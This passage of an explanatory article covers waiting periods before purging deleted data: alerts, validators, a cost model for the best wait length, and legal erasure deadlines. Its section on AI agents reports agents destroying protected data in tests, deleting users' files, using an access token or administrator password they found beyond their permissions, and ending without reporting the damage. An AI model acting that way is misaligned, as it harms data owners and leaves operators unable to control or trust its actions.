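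The system can send one daily summary that lists the largest and most unusual deletions first and asks a person to acknowledge it. If nobody does so within a working day, the system can notify a second person. The organisation should measure detection time from the deletion request to the acknowledgement. If no acknowledgement comes, postponing the purge is safer than treating silence as consent, unless a legal deadline prevents this.

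### Watching the total number of deletions

Some mistakes are obvious in the total number of deletions even when no user has noticed them. Google found that engineers are often reluctant to set alerts on deletion rates, because each user's rate varies so much over time. A user who deletes 5,000 photos in an afternoon may be tidying up. Google suggests adding up deletions across all users and sending an alert when the total passes an extreme threshold, such as ten times the 95th percentile.

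For a hypothetical service that sees fewer than 20,000 deletions on 95% of days, the alert would go off at 200,000. It would catch a faulty pipeline that removed 600,000 records overnight, but not the slow bug in Google's earlier example, which adds only 14,400 deletions a day. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the slow bug would cause false alarms whenever a large customer left or a team ran a planned clean-up. No threshold on totals would catch the loss of a single encryption key, however much data depended on it.

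The waiting period makes these alerts easier to run because they don't have to be instant. If a team counts once a day, a seven-day wait leaves about six days to investigate. Railway's 48-hour wait leaves about one day, so a team there would do better to count every hour.

### Checking the data itself

A validator is a program that checks whether records that should agree still do. Google runs several on Gmail every day, and Gmail's developers rely on them to reveal, within 24 hours, bugs that introduce inconsistencies. Google Drive's validators compare files with the folders that list them. In 2013 they repaired mismatches automatically, so engineers could leave the underlying fault until Monday rather than treat it as an emergency.

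A daily check for tracks that had lost their audio reference might have exposed the Google Music bug within a day or so of the pipeline's first run, instead of a month later. Even a 15-day wait would then have been long enough.

However, Gmail's validators use a significant share of its computing resources and can slow the service for users. The largest is too big to run in one day, so Google splits it into 10 to 14 parts and runs one a day. An error can therefore go unchecked for up to two weeks, and if the response takes three days, the wait has to be longer than 17 days. Engineers also abandon validators that fail every time someone makes a legitimate change, so Google advises checking only rules whose violation would be devastating for users.

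Dropbox purges deleted data only after checking it. When its storage system deletes a large block of data, it first moves the block to a trash area on the same disk. A program called the Trash Inspector then confirms that everything in the block either has a safe copy elsewhere or is also marked for deletion. The data stays for one more day after it passes, in case the inspector has a bug. If the inspection falls behind, the data stays longer, whereas a fixed waiting period would expire even if the data hadn't been checked. A second program sends an alert if any data moves or disappears without passing inspection.

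More than half of the workload on Dropbox's disks and databases comes from verification. Dropbox also tests the verifiers, since one that always reports zero errors may be broken. In one test, an engineer secretly corrupted data in a staging system. The verifiers quickly found every error except two, which the storage system had already repaired. Dropbox had someone from outside the storage team write one of the verifiers, because programmers who misunderstand their own system are likely to build the same misunderstanding into its tests.

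Validators are much worse at detecting a mistaken deletion that leaves the remaining records consistent, as when a program removes the wrong record together with everything that refers to it. Facebook has automatic checks for a related mistake, in which developers wrongly specify that deleting one item should also delete another. In a test by Cohn-Gordon and colleagues, these checks identified 89.5% of the kinds of link where the second item should survive. They cannot detect when an application requests the deletion of the wrong object, which is how Facebook lost the videos that nobody traced for two years.

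## What a longer wait costs, and how to find the best length

Even with good alerts, a few mistakes take months to notice. An organisation could catch many of them by waiting a year before every purge, but each extra day has drawbacks. Two Netflix engineers, Arvind and Liu, explain in *Architecting a Centralized Platform for Data Deletion at Netflix* that unintended deletions and not deleting data both cause harm. A wait is long enough when the drawbacks of one more day would outweigh its likely benefit.

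### Storage

Storage is the easiest cost to calculate, because Google Cloud charges the same for a soft-deleted file as for a live one. Noer and Roth (2024), in *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale*, give a formula:

monthly cost = waiting period × data deleted per month × storage price

In their example, a customer deletes 100,000 GB a month and waits seven days before the purge. The price is $0.02 per GB per month, which Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* still lists in 2026 for its Standard class in a US region. With 30.4375 days in an average month, the wait costs

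(7 / 30.4375) × 100,000 GB × $0.02 = $459.96 a month

For a customer who stores 1,000,000 GB in total, that adds 2.3% to the storage bill. Each extra day adds about $66 a month. A 30-day wait would cost $1,971 a month, or 9.9% of the bill, and the 90-day maximum would cost $5,914, or 29.6%.

The percentage is much higher for short-lived data. If a program deletes a temporary file after an hour, the customer pays for that hour and seven more days, or 169 hours of storage instead of one. Google Cloud recommends keeping such files in separate buckets (its containers for files) with soft deletion turned off.

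For some rarely used data, waiting costs nothing extra. Google Cloud's Coldline storage class has a lower price but charges for at least 90 days. In one of its pricing examples, a customer deletes 1,000 GB after 60 days and pays $14 for storage plus a $7 fee for the remaining 30 days. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, time spent soft-deleted counts towards the minimum. With a 30-day wait, the customer would pay the $7 for storage instead of as a fee, and the total would still be $21.

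Deleted data can also slow a database down. Arvind and Liu explain that when someone deletes a record in Cassandra, one of Netflix's databases, the system writes a marker called a tombstone and removes the data later. Until then, every search has to read past the tombstones, and after a bulk deletion this can take so long that requests time out. Removing the data also uses processing power that live users need. Arvind and Liu suggest adding a random amount of time to each record's expiry date so that the removals don't all happen at once. In a system with a waiting period, the random amount should only lengthen the wait.

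### Names, quotas and stalled automation

Some resources are expensive to keep even when nobody can use them. Azure's Managed HSM gives a customer dedicated hardware for storing keys. The hardware stays allocated to the customer while the module is soft-deleted, so the hourly charges continue, according to Microsoft's *Managed HSM soft-delete and purge protection*. Microsoft also keeps charging for reserved AI model capacity on a deleted Foundry resource (an Azure account for using AI models) until someone purges it. Deleted model deployments may still count against a customer's quota, according to Microsoft's support answer *Unable to create new deployments or edit existing deployments*, so a team that deletes one deployment to make room for another may not have enough quota to create the new one.

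Blocked names cause trouble for automated tests. Suppose a test creates an Azure key vault with the same name every night and deletes it each morning. The test fails on the second night because the name stays blocked for at least seven days unless someone purges the vault. If the vault has purge protection, nobody, including Microsoft, can free the name early, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*. Engineers can add the date to each name, but with the default 90-day wait, they will soon have 90 deleted vaults at a time.

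Google Cloud lets customers reuse the name of a deleted storage bucket during the wait, so automation keeps running. But once a new bucket has the name, nobody can restore the old one until someone removes the new one, so cancelling a mistaken deletion may take longer.

### Data that can still leak

An intruder can steal data that is pending deletion. If 1,000 customers close their accounts every day, a service with a 30-day wait holds the data of 30,000 former customers, and one with a 90-day wait holds the data of 90,000. Google Cloud reduces this risk by making soft-deleted files unreadable until someone restores them, but an intruder with permission to restore them can still read them. Nobody can purge the files early, so a customer who discovers a sensitive file among them has to wait for the delay to end.

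Google considers a long hidden delay impractical for services that promise to destroy deleted data within a reasonable time. When a deletion is urgent, most of the harm may come in the first few hours, so even a short wait may be too long. Such cases need an emergency override, because shortening the wait for every deletion would remove protection from those that aren't urgent.

A waiting period can also save money. Noer and Roth point out that organisations may delete old data more quickly if they know they can undo a mistake. Without a waiting period, a nervous team may keep everything.

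### A model of the best length

A simple model can weigh these costs against the cost of mistakes. It is only an illustration, with invented figures. For a wait of d days, it uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that a deletion request is a mistake.
- L is the loss if a mistaken deletion reaches the purge.
- G(d) is the chance that someone notices and cancels a mistaken deletion within d days. In the earlier notation, this is P(D + R < d).
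- c is the cost of each day of waiting.

The expected cost of a request is

C(d) = p·L·(1 − G(d)) + c·d

The first part is the expected loss from mistakes that nobody cancels in time, and it shrinks as the wait gets longer. The second part is the cost of waiting, which grows. The total is lowest where

p·L·g(d) = c

Here g is the density of G, or roughly the chance that a mistake is cancelled on day d. The left side is the expected saving from waiting one more day, and the right side is the cost of that day.

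To get a number, the model needs a shape for G. The simplest choice is an exponential distribution with mean τ (the Greek letter tau), in which a mistake that nobody has caught yet is equally likely to be caught on any following day. Then G(d) = 1 − e^(−d/τ), and the best length is

d* = τ·ln(p·L / (c·τ))

If p·L is no more than c·τ, the best length is zero.

Suppose 1% of requests are mistakes, an uncancelled mistake costs $200,000, people take five days on average to notice and cancel one, and each day of waiting costs $5. At Google Cloud's Standard price, $5 a day pays for about 7,600 GB. The best length is

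d* = 5 × ln(2,000 / 25) = 5 × ln 80 ≈ 22 days

| Wait | Expected loss from mistakes | Cost of waiting | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 7 days | $493 | $35 | $528 |
| 22 days | $25 | $110 | $135 |
| 30 days | $5 | $150 | $155 |
| 90 days | less than 1 cent | $450 | $450 |

Extending the wait from 7 days to 8 costs $5 and saves about $89 in expected losses, while extending it from 22 days to 23 costs the same but saves only about $4.45. Waiting eight days too long adds $20 to the total, compared with $57 for waiting eight days too little. An organisation that is unsure should therefore lean towards the longer wait.

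The model also gives a way to choose the share of mistakes to catch, for which the earlier 95% was only an example. At the best wait length, the share that slips through is c·τ / (p·L), which here is 1 in 80, so the best target is 98.75%. If each day of waiting cost $20, the best target would be 95% and the best wait would be 15 days.

Doubling the loss to $400,000 adds only about 3.5 days to the best wait, because L is inside the logarithm. Doubling the mean time to notice and cancel, from 5 days to 10, lengthens the best wait from 22 days to about 37. Halving it to 2.5 days shortens the best wait to about 13 days and cuts the total cost from $135 to $76. Faster detection therefore saves $59 per request in this example, which an organisation can compare with the cost of better alerts.

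Even if higher storage prices raised the cost of waiting by 87%, the best length in this example would fall by only about three days. Sayer (2026), in *Grand prix*, reports price rises of up to 87% for dedicated servers and cloud services at the French cloud company OVHcloud. Kovar (2026), in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*, reports that NetApp, which makes storage systems, raised its hard-drive prices by up to 40% in October.

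### When a few mistakes take much longer

A single average hides the slow mistakes. Suppose instead that people catch 90% of mistakes after 2 days on average, and the other 10% after 60 days on average. With p·L still at $2,000, the best length is where

900·e^(−d/2) + 3.33·e^(−d/60) = c

If each day of waiting costs $5, the best wait is about 12 days. By then people have cancelled nearly all the quick mistakes, but only 18% of the slow ones. Another day would save about $4.45 ($2.70 from slow mistakes and $1.75 from quick ones), which is less than the $5 it costs. At $1 a day, the best wait rises to about 72 days, by which time people have cancelled 70% of the slow mistakes.

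The average time across all these mistakes is 7.8 days. Putting that average into the simpler formula would give a wait of 31 days at $5 a day, with a total cost of $274 instead of $228. The chance of catching a mistake drops sharply after the first week or two and then stays low for months, but the formula assumes a smooth decline.

With a 12-day wait, slow mistakes still account for an expected loss of $164 per request, most of the $228 total. Holding every request for longer would reduce that loss, but this is expensive when each day costs $5.

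Backups may be cheaper than a longer wait. If they let engineers recover from a mistake after the purge for $20,000, a tenth of the original loss, the best wait falls from 12 days to 6 at $5 a day, and from 72 days to about 10 at $1 a day. These figures leave out the cost of the backups, which have to cover live data as well as deleted data. But backups can go into much cheaper storage. Google Cloud's Archive class costs about $0.0012 per GB per month, roughly a seventeenth of the Standard price, although it has a 365-day minimum charge and a fee for reading data back. Google Cloud does not let customers move soft-deleted files to a cheaper class.

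According to Google, many software projects combine several kinds of backup. They might keep expensive local snapshots for a few days, for quick recovery, and cheaper copies, made every two days, for longer. The older the copy, the harder the recovery, because engineers have to merge the old data with everything that has changed since. The $20,000 in the example represents the cost of that work.

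This approach fails for anything that has no backup, such as an encryption key that AWS generated. But waiting to delete a key can be very cheap, because a key takes up almost no space. If each day cost 5 cents and the other figures stayed the same, the best wait would be about 252 days, far longer than AWS or Google Cloud allows.

### What the model leaves out

An organisation can estimate p by dividing the number of requests that someone later cancelled or regretted by the total number of requests, though this leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed. L is usually a guess as well, since few people know what a database is worth until they lose it. But the best wait does not depend heavily on either. In the first example, if p were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best wait would be about 10 days, and if it were 10%, about 33 days. A tenfold error therefore changes the best wait by about 11.5 days.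 That is a large difference for a team choosing between one week and three, but the providers' own limits for keys differ by much more.

Mistaken deletions can also come in batches. In 2022, one mix-up caused an Atlassian script to delete 883 sites, and losing that many together is much worse than losing them one at a time over several years. Dividing the harm evenly among 883 requests would make each request look safer than it is.

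Attackers are a bigger problem for the model because they can find out how long the wait is. The model treats G as fixed, as if mistakes were discovered at the same pace whatever the wait. But if the wait grows from 7 days to 30, an attacker can stay quiet for 30 days. The longer wait still gives defenders more time to find the intruder by other means, but it helps less than the formula predicts. An alert that the attacker cannot switch off would help more than a longer wait.

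Some losses have no sensible price, such as the only records of a medical trial or data whose loss would close the company. An average can make the risk of such a loss look acceptable. In the first example, with a 22-day wait, about 1 request in 8,000 is a mistake that nobody cancels in time, so an organisation with 1,000 requests a year would have one about every eight years. It might accept that if each mistake cost $200,000, but not if a single one would close it.

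In that case it can drop L and set a limit on the risk instead. If N is the number of requests a year and ε is the number of losses a year that it will accept, the shortest acceptable wait is

d = τ·ln(N·p / ε)

With 1,000 requests a year, 1% of them mistaken, and a limit of one loss in a hundred years, the required wait is 5 × ln 1,000, or about 35 days. With the mixture of quick and slow mistakes, it is about 276 days. An organisation that cannot wait that long needs backups or a way to make the slow mistakes visible sooner.

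### Setting waits by tier

Estimating four quantities for every file is impractical, so it is better to sort assets into a few tiers and run the calculation once per tier. Noer and Roth suggest asking how important the data is, what other protection it already has, and how much protection the organisation can afford. The first two questions help to estimate L, and the third concerns c.

Each tier needs three numbers. The *floor* is the shortest wait anyone may choose without an emergency override. The *default* applies when nobody chooses. The *ceiling* is the longest wait allowed. It stops people from keeping deleted data for years, and it may have to meet a legal deadline. The table gives an invented example, with p at 1% throughout and all lengths in days.

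| Tier | L | c per day | τ | Model's best length | Floor | Default | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| test data and temporary files | $500 | $5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| internal documents | $20,000 | $5 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| production databases | $200,000 | $5 | 5 | 22 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| keys to irreplaceable data | $2,000,000 | $1 | 15 | 108 | 60 | 120 | 180 |

The defaults are rounded up because waiting slightly too long does less harm than waiting slightly too little. The minimum waits matter most against attackers. Someone who deletes a key by accident will probably leave the default in place, but someone who wants to destroy it will choose the shortest wait allowed. On AWS that is seven days, so the 30-day default gives no protection against an attacker who has permission to schedule deletions.

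Google Cloud gives similar advice for encryption keys. It recommends a longer minimum wait where an unwanted deletion would do more harm, for example to production data that the customer has a duty to retain, and a shorter one for development and testing or where the customer needs to crypto-shred data promptly. An organisation can set the minimum for all its new keys at 7, 15, 30, 60, 90 or 120 days. Google Cloud points out that this setting does not stop anyone from creating a key with a longer wait. To enforce a maximum, the organisation would have to check new keys itself.

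It is best to choose the tier when creating the asset, because some services do not allow changes later. Microsoft fixes the wait for an Azure key vault at creation, and a minimum wait set in Google Cloud does not affect existing keys. Google Cloud's file storage lets customers change a bucket's wait at any time, but the change applies only to later deletions, so an intruder cannot use it to shorten the wait for files already pending deletion.

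For organisations with too many buckets to review by hand, Noer and Roth suggest listing those where soft deletion would add more than a set percentage to the bill, say 20%, and turning it off there. This is quick, and it will mostly pick out temporary files. But the rule is based only on the cost of waiting, not on the possible loss. A busy bucket of customers' orders could exceed 20% and lose its protection, even though the orders are worth far more than the storage. Someone who knows the data should check the list before a script turns off soft deletion.

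### Whether AI agents' requests need a longer wait

If AI agents make more mistaken requests than people do, the best wait for their requests is longer under this model. In the first example, raising p from 1% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 22 days to 30. But nobody has a good estimate of p for agents.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested six small AI models on nine kinds of database. The tasks contained traps, such as an urgent instruction to free up disk space. With the databases' standard settings, the agents permanently destroyed protected data in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials, depending on the model. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of one table. These loss rates are not estimates of p, because the researchers designed the tasks to invite mistakes, counted trials instead of deletion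 requests, and used models much weaker than the best ones available.

Collections of incidents cannot supply the figure either, because they leave out the deletions that went well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, including demonstrated attacks. Among the cases where the reports made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. This is some evidence that L can be high, since many users had no other copy.

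The chance of a mistake also depends on how people set up the agent. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, reviewed reports from July of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleting users' files and found that in each case the agent had full access and no sandbox (a restricted area that limits what a program can touch). We can't calculate a rate without knowing how many people used each setting, but we would expect this pattern if sandboxes work.

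Training also changes the rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous command. OpenAI had found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's own edits. It therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. An estimate of p made for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

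A stronger reason for a longer wait is that people may take longer to notice an agent's mistakes than their own. In the first example, doubling the time to notice and cancel has the same effect as multiplying p by 20. A person who deletes a folder knows that they did it, but an operator may not know that an agent has deleted one. In Kaya and colleagues' tests, at least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report from the agent, mostly because it ran out of its 15 permitted turns first. Stronger models may report more reliably, but an operator should not depend on these reports to learn of mistakes.

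A longer wait for agents works only if the system can tell that an agent made the request. An agent that uses a person's credentials looks like that person to the system. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. In 24 of Kaya and colleagues' 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, agents used an administrator's password that the researchers had left in a table.

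For valuable assets, it is safer to set a wait that is long enough for agents and apply it to everyone. In the first example, this would raise the wait for a person's request from 22 days to 30 and add about $20 to its expected cost. Temporary files that an agent made for its own task are easy to recreate, and a busy agent may delete thousands a day, so they belong in the tier with no wait, provided the agent cannot move other files into that tier.

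## Fitting the wait inside legal deadlines for erasure

When data is about a person, the maximum wait allowed by law may be shorter than the wait a cost model would give. If a customer asks a European company to erase her records, the company cannot keep them for 90 days just because the model produced that number. The time it has depends on where she lives and on whether the law requires the company to destroy the data by the deadline or only to stop people from seeing it.

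### The deadlines and when they start

In the EU, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, requires an organisation to erase someone's data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies, such as the person withdrawing consent. The article does not set a deadline in days.

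Under Article 12(3), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces on its website, an organisation must tell the person what action it has taken within one month of receiving their request. It can take two further months where necessary, given the complexity and number of requests. It doesn't need permission to extend, but it must tell the person about the extension and give reasons within the first month. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long does an organisation have to respond to my access request?* explains the same rule for people who want a copy of their data.

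Strictly, the one-month deadline applies only to the reply, while Article 17 sets a vaguer limit for the erasure itself, "without undue delay". In practice, finishing both within the month is safest, because an organisation can't truthfully report an erasure it hasn't carried out.

California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2026), gives businesses 45 calendar days from receiving an erasure request to respond, however long they take to verify the requester's identity. They can take another 45 days if they notify the requester and explain why. Europe is more lenient about verification, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's national regulators sit, accepts in its guidelines on access requests that the one-month deadline can pause while an organisation waits for proof of identity, provided it asked promptly.

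California has separate rules for data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Residents can send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state website. According to the CPPA's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, brokers have had to collect these requests at least once every 45 days since 1 August 2026. The state's Delete Act, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, then requires them to delete the data within 45 days of receiving a request. A request sent just after a broker has collected the previous ones can therefore wait 90 days, the figure TechInformed gives.

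On 27 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that cuts both periods to 30 days, according to GovBuddy's *AB 883* (2026). Venable's *State Quick Hits* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's starting date. The longest possible delay should then fall from 90 days to 60.

The shortest deadlines concern harmful content. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images shared without the subject's consent. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026. The duty also covers identical copies that the platform knows about, according to another FTC notice (2026). The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives platforms one hour to comply after an authority sends them a removal order.

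| Law | When the period starts | Deadline | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 17 | a ground for erasure applies | without undue delay | erase the data |
| GDPR, Article 12(3) | it receives the request | one month, plus two if necessary | report what it has done |
| California, most businesses | it receives the request | 45 days, plus 45 if necessary | erase the data and reply |
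| California, data brokers | it collects the request | 45 days (30 from January 2027) | erase the data |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | it receives a valid request | 48 hours | remove the image and known copies |
| EU terrorist content regulation | it receives an order | one hour | remove the content or disable access |

### Hiding data and destroying it

The terrorist content regulation requires a waiting period before deletion, even though it gives platforms only one hour to comply with a removal order. A platform can comply by disabling access to the material, and it must then preserve the material for six months in case the uploader appeals or the police need it. Purging the material within the hour would breach this preservation duty, even though it would meet the deadline.

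The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to "remove" an image, which most naturally means taking it off the service. A platform that makes the image unreachable within 48 hours has stopped it from spreading, and a short delay before permanent deletion would let the platform restore the image if the report was false. But the victim has good reason to fear a hidden copy that hundreds of employees can open, so the platform should let very few people see the copy and keep it for days rather than months.

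Hiding personal data does not satisfy Article 17. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports on a year in which 32 authorities questioned organisations about erasure. Some of the 764 organisations that replied let people delete an account or profile but kept the data in their internal systems, and thought they had complied. After a soft deletion, the organisation therefore still has to purge the data.

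Hiding the data at once still matters because it limits what can go wrong during the wait. If an organisation needs time to decide whether it must grant a request, the EDPB suggests that it restrict the data in the meantime. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, this means the organisation may store the data but do little else with it. A pending deletion can have the same effect if it also keeps the data out of marketing, analytics and search.

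### A time budget for one request

If a company receives an erasure request on 1 February, the one-month deadline falls on 1 March, 28 days later. A company that wants one schedule for the whole year should therefore plan for 28 days. The durations below are invented.

| Step | Days allowed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the data and acknowledge the request | same day | day 0 |
| Check identity and any legal reason to keep the data | 5 | day 5 |
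| Waiting period | 14 | day 19 |
| Purge live systems | 5 | day 24 |
| Confirm the erasure to the person | 1 | day 25 |
| Spare time, in case a purge fails | 3 | day 28 |
| Last backup expires | 90 after the purge | day 114 |

The other steps take 14 of the 28 days, so the longest wait that fits is 14 days. If the company checks identity during the waiting period instead of before it, the limit rises to 19 days. This works only if the company hides the data before it confirms who is asking. Someone who has stolen the customer's password could then lock her out for a few days, but being locked out might alert her to the theft.

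| Waiting period | Confirmation sent | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | day 18 | fits | fits |
| 14 days | day 25 | fits | fits |
| 30 days | day 41 | only with an extension | fits |
| 60 days | day 71 | only with an extension | only with an extension |
| 90 days | day 101 | too long even with one | too long even with one |

The default 30-day wait at AWS and Google Cloud is too long for Europe's one-month deadline for erasure because it would leave no time for the other steps.

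Companies can measure how long their own erasure steps take. The Czech authority's report, which the EDPB (2026) published in an annex of national reports, describes 20 private companies, mostly online retailers. They took a week on average to comply fully with a request, but up to three or four weeks in harder cases. A company that needs one week has about three weeks left for a wait, while one that needs four has none and would have to speed up its purges before it could add a wait to protect against mistakes.

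Shortening the wait to 14 days reduces that protection. In the earlier example, where people took five days on average to notice and cancel a mistake, they would cancel 94% of mistakes within 14 days and 99.8% within 30. Messaging the customer at an address she is likely to check might recover much of the difference.

The earlier model also assumed that every day of waiting costs the same, which stops being true at a legal deadline. California can fine a data broker $200 per request for each day it fails to delete the data, according to Fenwick (2026). A broker that is 15 days late on 1,000 requests could be fined $3 million. Freshfields' *DROP is Live* (2026) counted more than 345,000 requests by August. GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though actual fines may be far smaller. The EDPB mentions a Dutch fine of €6,000 for an organisation that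 ignored removal requests and had no process for handling them.

### Why 60 days needs a legal argument

Google found that most account hijackings and data integrity problems came to light within 60 days, but an operator that waited that long before every purge would need to extend the GDPR's deadline each time. With the steps above, it would confirm the erasure on day 71, within the three months allowed with an extension. It would have to justify each extension by the complexity and number of requests, and a wait that is the same for every request has little to do with either. Only a quarter of the Czech companies had ever extended the deadline, and they did so rarely, usually because they needed more information.

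The operator could instead reply within the month that it has hidden the data and will purge it on day 60. This is a better argument because Article 12(3) requires information about the action taken. But Article 17 still applies, so the operator would have to show that the remaining delay is not undue. Google's imprecise 60-day figure would be weak support. The operator would need its own records of false requests that people discovered between day 14 and day 60, and would have to explain why faster alerts would not have exposed them.

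### Backups and data "beyond use"

In the time budget, the company confirms the erasure on day 25, although copies remain in backups until day 114. Whether this is legal depends on where the company operates.

California has the clearest rule. A business can leave data it has been asked to delete in a backup until it restores that backup to an active system or uses it for a sale, disclosure or other commercial purpose. The CPPA's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism* (2026) gives data brokers nearly the same allowance.

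The UK kept the right to erasure after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the ICO (Information Commissioner's Office), expects organisations to erase backups too, but accepts that the data may stay there until something overwrites it. Meanwhile they must put it "beyond use" and be absolutely clear with people about what happens to it. The idea is older than the GDPR. The IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals, listed the regulator's four conditions at the time:

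- The organisation does not try to use the data in any way that could affect the person.
- No other organisation has access to it.
- Technical and organisational measures protect it.
- The organisation will delete it permanently when it becomes able to.

Putting data "beyond use" is a good justification for keeping a backup that a company has to overwrite as a whole, but a much weaker one for keeping soft-deleted data in live systems. An operator could probably meet the first three conditions by hiding the soft-deleted data well. But the fourth concerns data that an organisation cannot yet delete, and an operator with a waiting period could purge the data today. The ICO's guidance for law enforcement bodies likewise recommends putting data beyond use where deletion is not technically possible.

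EU regulators have not settled what "without undue delay" means for backups, though the EDPB says it may issue guidance. Half of the authorities that took part in the EDPB's study raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for them and let old copies expire. One authority found it hard to tell whether an organisation that deleted data in stages over long periods was acting without undue delay. Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure* (2026) concludes that most organisations do just enough to get by, a harsher assessment than in the EDPB's study, where nearly two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average.

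The EDPB accepts that altering a backup is sometimes unwise, since an organisation may need it intact after a ransomware attack, but says the organisation should then keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. If it restores a backup from 1 March on 20 April, everyone whose data it purged between those dates is back in the database, and it has to repeat those purges before it lets users in. To do so, it needs a list of the purges, kept for as long as its oldest backup. It has to store the list outside the database, or restoring the backup would replace the list with an old version that lacks the latest requests. The list needs only a few identifiers per person. California's rules explicitly require data brokers to keep the minimum information they need for a similar purpose, which is to avoid collecting the same person's data again.

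Google Cloud's published deletion timeline is much longer than a month. After a customer requests deletion, it allows up to 30 days for recovery, about two months to remove the data from active systems, and six months for it to expire from backups, all counted from the request. Many deletions may finish before these limits. But if the company in the time budget stored its records there and asked Google to delete them on day 19, the last live copy might remain until about day 79 and the last backup until about day 199.

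The legal duty to the customer rests mainly with the company, which chose both the waiting period and the supplier. It can't promise complete destruction by day 25. In an honest confirmation, it would tell her that nobody can use the data any more and give the date by which the last copies will expire. If the company keeps Google's optional soft deletion turned on, it should count that wait as part of its own 14 days.

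### Whether the wait is itself an undue delay

The case against waiting starts with the person's right to decide. If she has asked for erasure and proved who she is, and the company can erase her data today, every extra day adds to the risk that data she wanted gone will leak. The EDPB discusses delays needed to assess a request or to carry it out, and a safety wait is neither. Article 12 also requires organisations to make it easier for people to use their rights. A company that sends daily messages urging a customer to come back is using the wait to keep customers, and privacy advocates have good reason to object.

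Operators defend the wait by pointing out that some erasure requests are accidental or come from account hijackers. The GDPR supports them, because it requires organisations to protect personal data against accidental loss and counts unlawful destruction as a data breach. A company that promptly erases someone's data at a hijacker's request has not respected the owner's rights. Operators' own systems can also delete data by mistake. Google Music's privacy deletion pipeline, for example, removed tracks that nobody had asked it to delete.

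Regulators recognise that people make mistakes. California lets a business ask people to submit an online deletion request and then confirm it separately. The EDPB's examples of good practice include warning people about the consequences of permanent deletion. The EDPB also describes one system, which moves data out of employees' reach and erases it a month later, as "interesting". Operators should be careful about using that example to justify delaying a requested erasure, because the system acts when a retention period ends and no one is waiting for an answer.

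The rules for data brokers resolve the conflict differently. A broker may not contact people to verify their deletion requests, and people can't cancel a request until 45 days after making it. From January, a broker may have to delete the data before the person can cancel. A person loses almost nothing if a company she has never dealt with deletes its file on her, so this makes sense for brokers, though it would be reckless for an email account. The state also checks that she lives in California before it accepts the request. A broker may still want to wait a few days to catch errors in its own matching software, but it doesn't need to give her time to reconsider.

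A wait of a week or two seems defensible for data that its owner would miss, if the company hides the data at once and can show how many false requests the wait has caught. A uniform 60-day wait that the company copied from its database settings is much harder to defend.

### A separate wait for verified erasure requests

A company can set different waits for different kinds of deletion. When an engineer deletes a production database by mistake, no customer has requested erasure, so the one-month limit for answering requests does not apply and a 30-day wait may be reasonable. Verified erasure requests can follow a shorter schedule. Atlassian, for instance, has a separate process for customers who need immediate deletion.

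Checking identity removes many of the false requests, so the best wait in the model is also shorter here. In the earlier example, reducing the share of mistakes from 1% to 0.1% shortened the best wait from 22 days to about 10, which fits easily in the time available.

This works only if the check stops hijackers. If the company sends a confirmation link to an email account that the hijacker controls, the hijacker will click it. A stronger check uses something the hijacker is less likely to have, such as a second contact address that was on file before any recent change. The company could also let customers choose between immediate erasure and a 14-day wait. Customers who are sure could then skip the wait, but a hijacker would also choose immediate erasure, so that option should require the stronger check.

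Software has to distinguish verified erasure requests from deletions that must wait longer. If an AI agent or a script can label any deletion as a verified erasure request, it can avoid the longer wait. Only the system that checks identity should be able to apply the label, and each label should cover one person's records, never a whole database.

Crypto-shredding can shorten the last part of the time budget. If each customer's data is encrypted with its own key, destroying that key at the end of the wait also makes the backups unreadable, so the company doesn't have to wait 90 days for them to expire.

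A cloud key service may impose a wait, such as AWS's seven-day minimum, which the company has to fit into the month. Many companies would instead keep the customers' keys in a small database and encrypt it with one main key. But if they keep backups of that database for 90 days, the destroyed keys survive for 90 days too. They need to keep those backups for a much shorter time, and they could then lose every customer's data if the key database fails.

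Crypto-shredding also prevents engineers from restoring a mistakenly erased account from a backup once its key is gone. Article 17 does not mention crypto-shredding, and an organisation that relies on the technique has to be confident that no copy of the key exists and that nobody will break the encryption later.

### Duties to keep data

Article 17 exempts some data from erasure, including data that an organisation needs for legal claims or must keep under EU or national law. Tax law may require a shop to keep a customer's invoice for years, for example, but that doesn't justify keeping a list of the products she looked at. The EDPB found that one organisation applied the longest retention period for any of its activities to all of them. It is better to split the request, purge the data that no exception covers, and restrict access to the rest. California law likewise lets a business use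 the retained data only for the purpose that justified keeping it.

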